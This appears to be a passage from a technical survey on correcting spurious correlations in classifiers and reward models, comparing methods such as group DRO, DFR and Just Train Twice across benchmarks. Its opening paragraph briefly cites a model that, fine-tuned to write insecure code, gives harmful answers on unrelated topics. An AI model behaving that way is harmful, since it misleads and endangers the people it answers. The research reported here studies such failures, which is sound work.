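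*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs no groups. It addresses cases such as a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The method fine-tunes the model once and identifies the unintended factor from the changed weights. Then, in a new run, it blocks updates that would increase the model's reliance on that factor.

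Reward models are a more natural setting for worst-group training. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model. It learns from pairs of answers by maximising the probability of the human preference,

$$P(\text{preferred beats rejected})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where the margin *m* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. If people usually preferred the longer answer, the model may learn to reward length. A script could then define two groups, pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes earlier work that balanced preference data by length.

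Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that labels for cues such as tone and flattery are often hard to obtain, which limits group DRO. Their method measures each suspected cue with a simple rule or a language model and penalises its correlation with the reward, so the developer still has to list the cues.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report one of the clearer results for reweighting. They use rules to rewrite the preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content, and measure how much the margin changes. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the average change plus a penalty for reversed preferences, the pair's training weight is

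$$w_i=\max(0.1,\ 1-s_i).$$

A pair with *s<sub>i</sub>* = 0.4 keeps 60% of its weight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are less reliable, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model improved from below chance to chance on the hard part.

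Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's hard-set accuracy to 38.5%, and results improved steadily with more frequent updates. But in Just Train Twice, frequent updates hurt performance. A likely reason is that DynaCF directly tests whether the model relies on the cue, whereas an error set loses minority examples as soon as the model fits them.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates new training pairs without naming any spurious cue. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, then writes versions that differ in one of them. It also writes pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, which count as ties. The method therefore requires knowledge of the core features instead of the shortcut. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, improved by up to 5.4%, but this average doesn't measure how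 much the worst group gained.

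## How large the gains are in independent tests

Most of the scores so far come from the papers that introduced each method. A reported gain is the new method's score minus the score of a baseline, usually ERM, that the same researchers trained. Both scores depend on tuning, and independent comparisons often show smaller gains.

### The ERM baseline

ERM's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% across the main method papers and is 85.5% in one comparison of balancing methods. Brackets show the standard deviation between runs where the papers give it.

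| Source | ERM, worst group | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | standard settings, 300 epochs |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% (4.7) | best of 16 random combinations |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | tuned on group-labelled validation data |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% (2.4) | no group labels |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | best of 50 random combinations, on group-labelled validation data |

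A new method that scored 90% would appear to gain 30 points over the first baseline, 15 over the fourth and less than 5 over the last.

All five baselines use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so most of the spread must come from training and model selection. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM baseline fell far below 60% with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. Yang and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes but not over the L2 penalty. Their ERM result stayed at 69.1% even when they chose the model by its accuracy on the test groups. Chance also contributes, because with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, two runs with identical settings would differ by about five points on average.

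Changing the pretrained weights can change the baseline even more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on Waterbirds from three sets of weights. ERM scored 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet, 69.9% with the larger version of ImageNet, and 82.7% with SWAG's 3.6 billion images. With the same weights, deep feature reweighting (DFR) scored 80.4%, 87.2% and 87.5%. DFR's gain shrank from 29 points to 5, mainly because ERM improved. A gain is informative only if the baseline had the same pretrained network, a similar search budget and the same labels for tuning as the method being tested.

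### Published scores by level of supervision

The next table gives published worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs where available and average accuracy in brackets. Most figures come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. The class-balanced DFR row comes from Yang and colleagues, who used a smaller version of CivilComments.

| Group labels | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
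|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 46.9 ± 2.8 (95.3) | 74.9 ± 2.4 (98.1) | 65.9 ± 0.3 (82.8) | 55.6 ± 0.6 (92.1) |
| None | DFR, balanced by class | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 63.8 ± 0.0 | 64.4 ± 0.1 |
| Validation, for tuning | Just Train Twice | 81.1 (88.0) | 86.7 (93.3) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Validation, for tuning | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.8 ± 0.9 (89.9) | 88.5 ± 0.3 (90.9) | – | 68.9 ± 2.1 (81.7) |
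| Validation, for fitting | Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.8 ± 1.3 (92.8) | 89.0 ± 0.6 (92.2) | 76.6 ± 0.7 (79.9) | 69.9 ± 2.0 (88.2) |
| Validation, for fitting | DFR | 88.3 ± 1.1 (91.3) | 92.9 ± 0.2 (94.2) | 74.7 ± 0.7 (82.1) | 70.1 ± 0.8 (87.2) |
| Training and validation | Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | – |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 88.9 (92.9) | 91.4 (93.5) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

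Methods that use group labels improve on ERM by clearly more than the variation between runs. The smallest gain is 3 points, for group subsampling on MultiNLI, and most are above 10.

Differences among the stronger methods are much less certain. On CelebA, Correct-n-Contrast, Spread Spurious Attribute, DFR and group DRO are within 1.5 points of each other, which is about one standard deviation. On CivilComments, all five methods that use group labels score between 68.9% and 70.1%, so the extra labels bring no measurable benefit there. But DFR beats Spread Spurious Attribute by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, group subsampling is well behind on MultiNLI, and Just Train Twice is about seven points below the leading methods on CelebA.

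Even these standard deviations understate the uncertainty. They usually come from rerunning one chosen configuration with new random seeds, so they omit the luck in choosing it. Group DRO and Just Train Twice have no reported spread in this comparison.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, reduces these differences by running 20 algorithms on 12 datasets under one protocol. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations and reran the best one with three seeds. They repeated the comparison with group labels on both the training and validation data, on the validation data only, and on neither. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

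They also separated spurious correlations from other reasons why a group may do badly. If *x*<sub>core</sub> is the core feature and *a* the attribute, the probability of a label is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. In the Waterbirds training set, a land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by about 19 (the second factor), and the larger number of landbirds multiplies them by 3.3 (the third).

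Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift between training and test data:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not at test time.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some attribute values are missing from training altogether.

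Yang and colleagues measured spurious correlation with the normalized mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, and no other dataset scores above 0.13. MultiNLI scores 0.04 and CivilComments 0.02, and Yang and colleagues do not list either as having a spurious correlation. MultiNLI and CivilComments are two of the four standard benchmarks, so half of the standard set is a weak test of whether a method removes a strong shortcut.

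The table shows worst-group accuracy without group labels for training or validation. Methods that normally balance groups have to balance classes instead, so the group DRO column shows results from training on the worst class.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, by class | DFR, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious, attribute, class | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
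| CelebA | spurious, class | 57.6% | 48.3% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift | spurious | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CheXpert | attribute, class | 41.7% | 60.4% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | attribute, class | 63.2% | 51.0% | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.4% | 65.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| NICO++ | attribute, class, generalization | 35.0% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
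| ImageNetBG | generalization | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Living17 | generalization | 27.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Mean | | 58.8% | 57.9% | 63.1% | 65.4% |

The other two datasets, MIMICNotes and CXR-Multisite, have conflicting results. ERM scores 80.4% and 50.1% on them in the main comparison, but 18.7% and 0.0% in an appendix where Yang and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the worst test group. Choosing models that way should not lower the scores, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

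DFR has the highest mean in the table, but its gain comes entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, where it gained 16 to 34 points. On the other seven datasets it was 0.6 points worse than ERM on average. CheXpert has almost no correlation between patient group and label, and resampling the classes reached 74.3% there, so DFR's gain on CheXpert, the largest in the table, is mostly a correction for class imbalance.

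Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not much with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalization. Living17 is a partial exception to the last conclusion, because training on the worst class gained 3.4 points there and one form of classifier retraining gained 5.4.

A further experiment helps explain the pattern. They trained the features and the final classifier separately, each with either ordinary or balanced data, and measured the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM:

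| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

This supports last-layer retraining for shortcuts, but suggests that ERM features are not always good enough. When some attribute values are merely rare, retraining the last layer does not help, and the small available gain comes from better features.

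With group labels, Yang and colleagues chose models using the test groups, so their results are upper limits for each method. DFR still did well, at 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Group DRO came close to its published scores on CelebA (89.0%) and MultiNLI (76.0%), but reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds, compared with the published 91.4%. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues did not search over L2 penalties, since Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% on Waterbirds with standard regularization.

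Just Train Twice shows the largest gap between original and independent results. Liu and colleagues found an average gain of 16.2 points over ERM on the four standard benchmarks. In SubpopBench, the method gained 3.3 points on the same four benchmarks with selection on the test groups and lost 5.2 points without group labels.

The search range probably put the method at a disadvantage on CelebA. The first model had to train for 20% to 80% of 30,000 steps, or at least 2.4 epochs, while Liu and colleagues had stopped theirs after one or two. An independent test thus measures how a method performs under a particular tuning budget, and the method may be capable of better results. The lower figure may be more realistic for a developer with a similar budget and no detailed knowledge of the method.

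### Very few minority examples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study that used much less data. They used a synthetic set of coloured squares, two tasks on CelebA, tissue images from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. For each of the first four, they made one version with two minority groups and one with a single minority group. Each of these eight versions had 800 training and 200 validation images, including only eight training and two validation images from each minority group. The follicle images kept their natural proportions and formed a ninth version.

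A ResNet-18 trained by ERM from random weights served as the starting point. Delzer and Bender then tried to correct it with group DRO, DFR and three methods that use explanations of the network's predictions:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute, and projects every image's features so that they no longer differ along it.
- RR-ClArC keeps the features but adds a penalty on how strongly the output changes along that direction. If *v* is the direction, *z* the features and *h* the remaining layers, the basic penalty is (∇<sub>z</sub>*h*(*z*)·*v*)².
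- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates a small edit to each image that flips the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

Every method except CFKD needs group labels. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with true group labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. They got usable SpRAy labels for five of the nine versions. The table shows their average worst-group test accuracies.

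| Method | Nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| CFKD, no group labels | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

CFKD has the best average, and Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally work better. But the comparison favours CFKD, which received information that the other methods did not. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

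Delzer and Bender, by contrast, tested the two standard methods, group DRO and DFR, under unfavourable conditions. They applied group DRO to a network that was already trained, often with a training loss close to zero, instead of using it from the start. DFR had no held-out data and refitted the last layer on as few as 32 training images, most of which the network already classified correctly. On the follicle images, where it had 372 images to fit, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

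The rankings also changed between datasets. On the tissue images with one minority group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

SpRAy worked well only when the spurious attribute was simple. On the version of CelebA where a watermark's opacity predicted smiling, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Where gender predicted blond hair, SpRAy often grouped images by background colour instead and gave no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most clusters by hand, knowing which attribute they were looking for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

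Label errors do not explain all the differences between the last two columns. On the squares with two minority groups, only three of the 1,000 SpRAy labels were wrong, yet RR-ClArC scored 53.6% with true labels and 75.2% with SpRAy labels. On the watermark task, group DRO scored 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the much less accurate SpRAy labels. Both differences are larger than most of the gaps between methods.

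Model selection is a likely cause. A model with 40% accuracy on each of two minority groups would classify all four minority validation images correctly about 2.6% of the time, so a search over 100 such models would produce two or three with a perfect minority score. The study is good evidence that corrections become unreliable at this scale, but it does little to support any particular ranking of the methods.

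### The cost in precision and average accuracy

Higher worst-group accuracy can come with more false alarms. The next table gives results from Yang and colleagues with group labels and model selection on the test groups. It shows precision for the class where it is lowest. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group | Precision | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
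|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 3.3% |
| | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 91.4% | 8.0% |
| | DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 91.9% | 8.9% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% | 85.4% | 8.1% |
| | Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% | 81.8% | 12.2% |
| | DFR | 69.6% | 52.3% | 83.3% | 16.6% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 84.1% | 12.9% |
| | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 88.8% | 9.1% |
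| | DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 92.3% | 7.1% |

On CelebA, about 24% of the people ERM labeled blond were not blond, compared with 37% for DFR and 38% for group DRO. On CivilComments, half of the comments group DRO flagged were harmless. Yang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but every measure improved on Waterbirds.

The difference arises because the Waterbirds test set splits backgrounds evenly. Half of its landbirds are on water, and ERM mistakes many of them for waterbirds. At the training set's group proportions, the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported for ERM imply that 94% of the birds it labels as waterbirds are waterbirds. For a classifier with 93% accuracy on every group, that share would be only 80%.

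Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the same way. On Waterbirds, DFR lowered it by 3.9 points in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, who weighted the groups by their training shares, but raised it by 8.2 points in SubpopBench, which counts every test image equally. The loss in average accuracy associated with robustness methods therefore applies to data that resemble the training set.

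A developer can estimate when the cost is worth paying. Suppose a robust method lowers accuracy on the majority groups by *d* points and raises it on the minority groups by *u* points. Overall accuracy improves if the minority groups' share of new data is above

$$m^*=\frac{d}{d+u}.$$

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classifies 98.6% of majority images and 73.1% of minority images. A robust classifier with 93% accuracy on every group would be 5.6 points less accurate on majority images and 19.9 points more accurate on minority images, so the two would make equally many errors at a minority share, *m*\*, of 22%. ERM would make fewer errors below that share, including at the training share of 5%, and the robust classifier would make fewer above it.

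At the 5% share, the robust classifier is still better if a mistake on a minority image does more than about five times as much harm as one on a majority image. That may be true of a missed disease, or of a system that repeatedly fails the same group of people. If the correlation is stable and all errors matter equally, ERM is better, and Yang and colleagues warn that robust methods could cause additional harm in such cases.

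Some gains also reduce average accuracy much more than others. On MultiNLI, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. On CXR-Multisite, where 98.3% of the patients are healthy, ERM classified every patient as healthy, so its worst-group accuracy was 0%. With group labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 22.2%, but average accuracy fell by 19 points to 79.3%, and only about 11% of its pneumonia diagnoses were correct.
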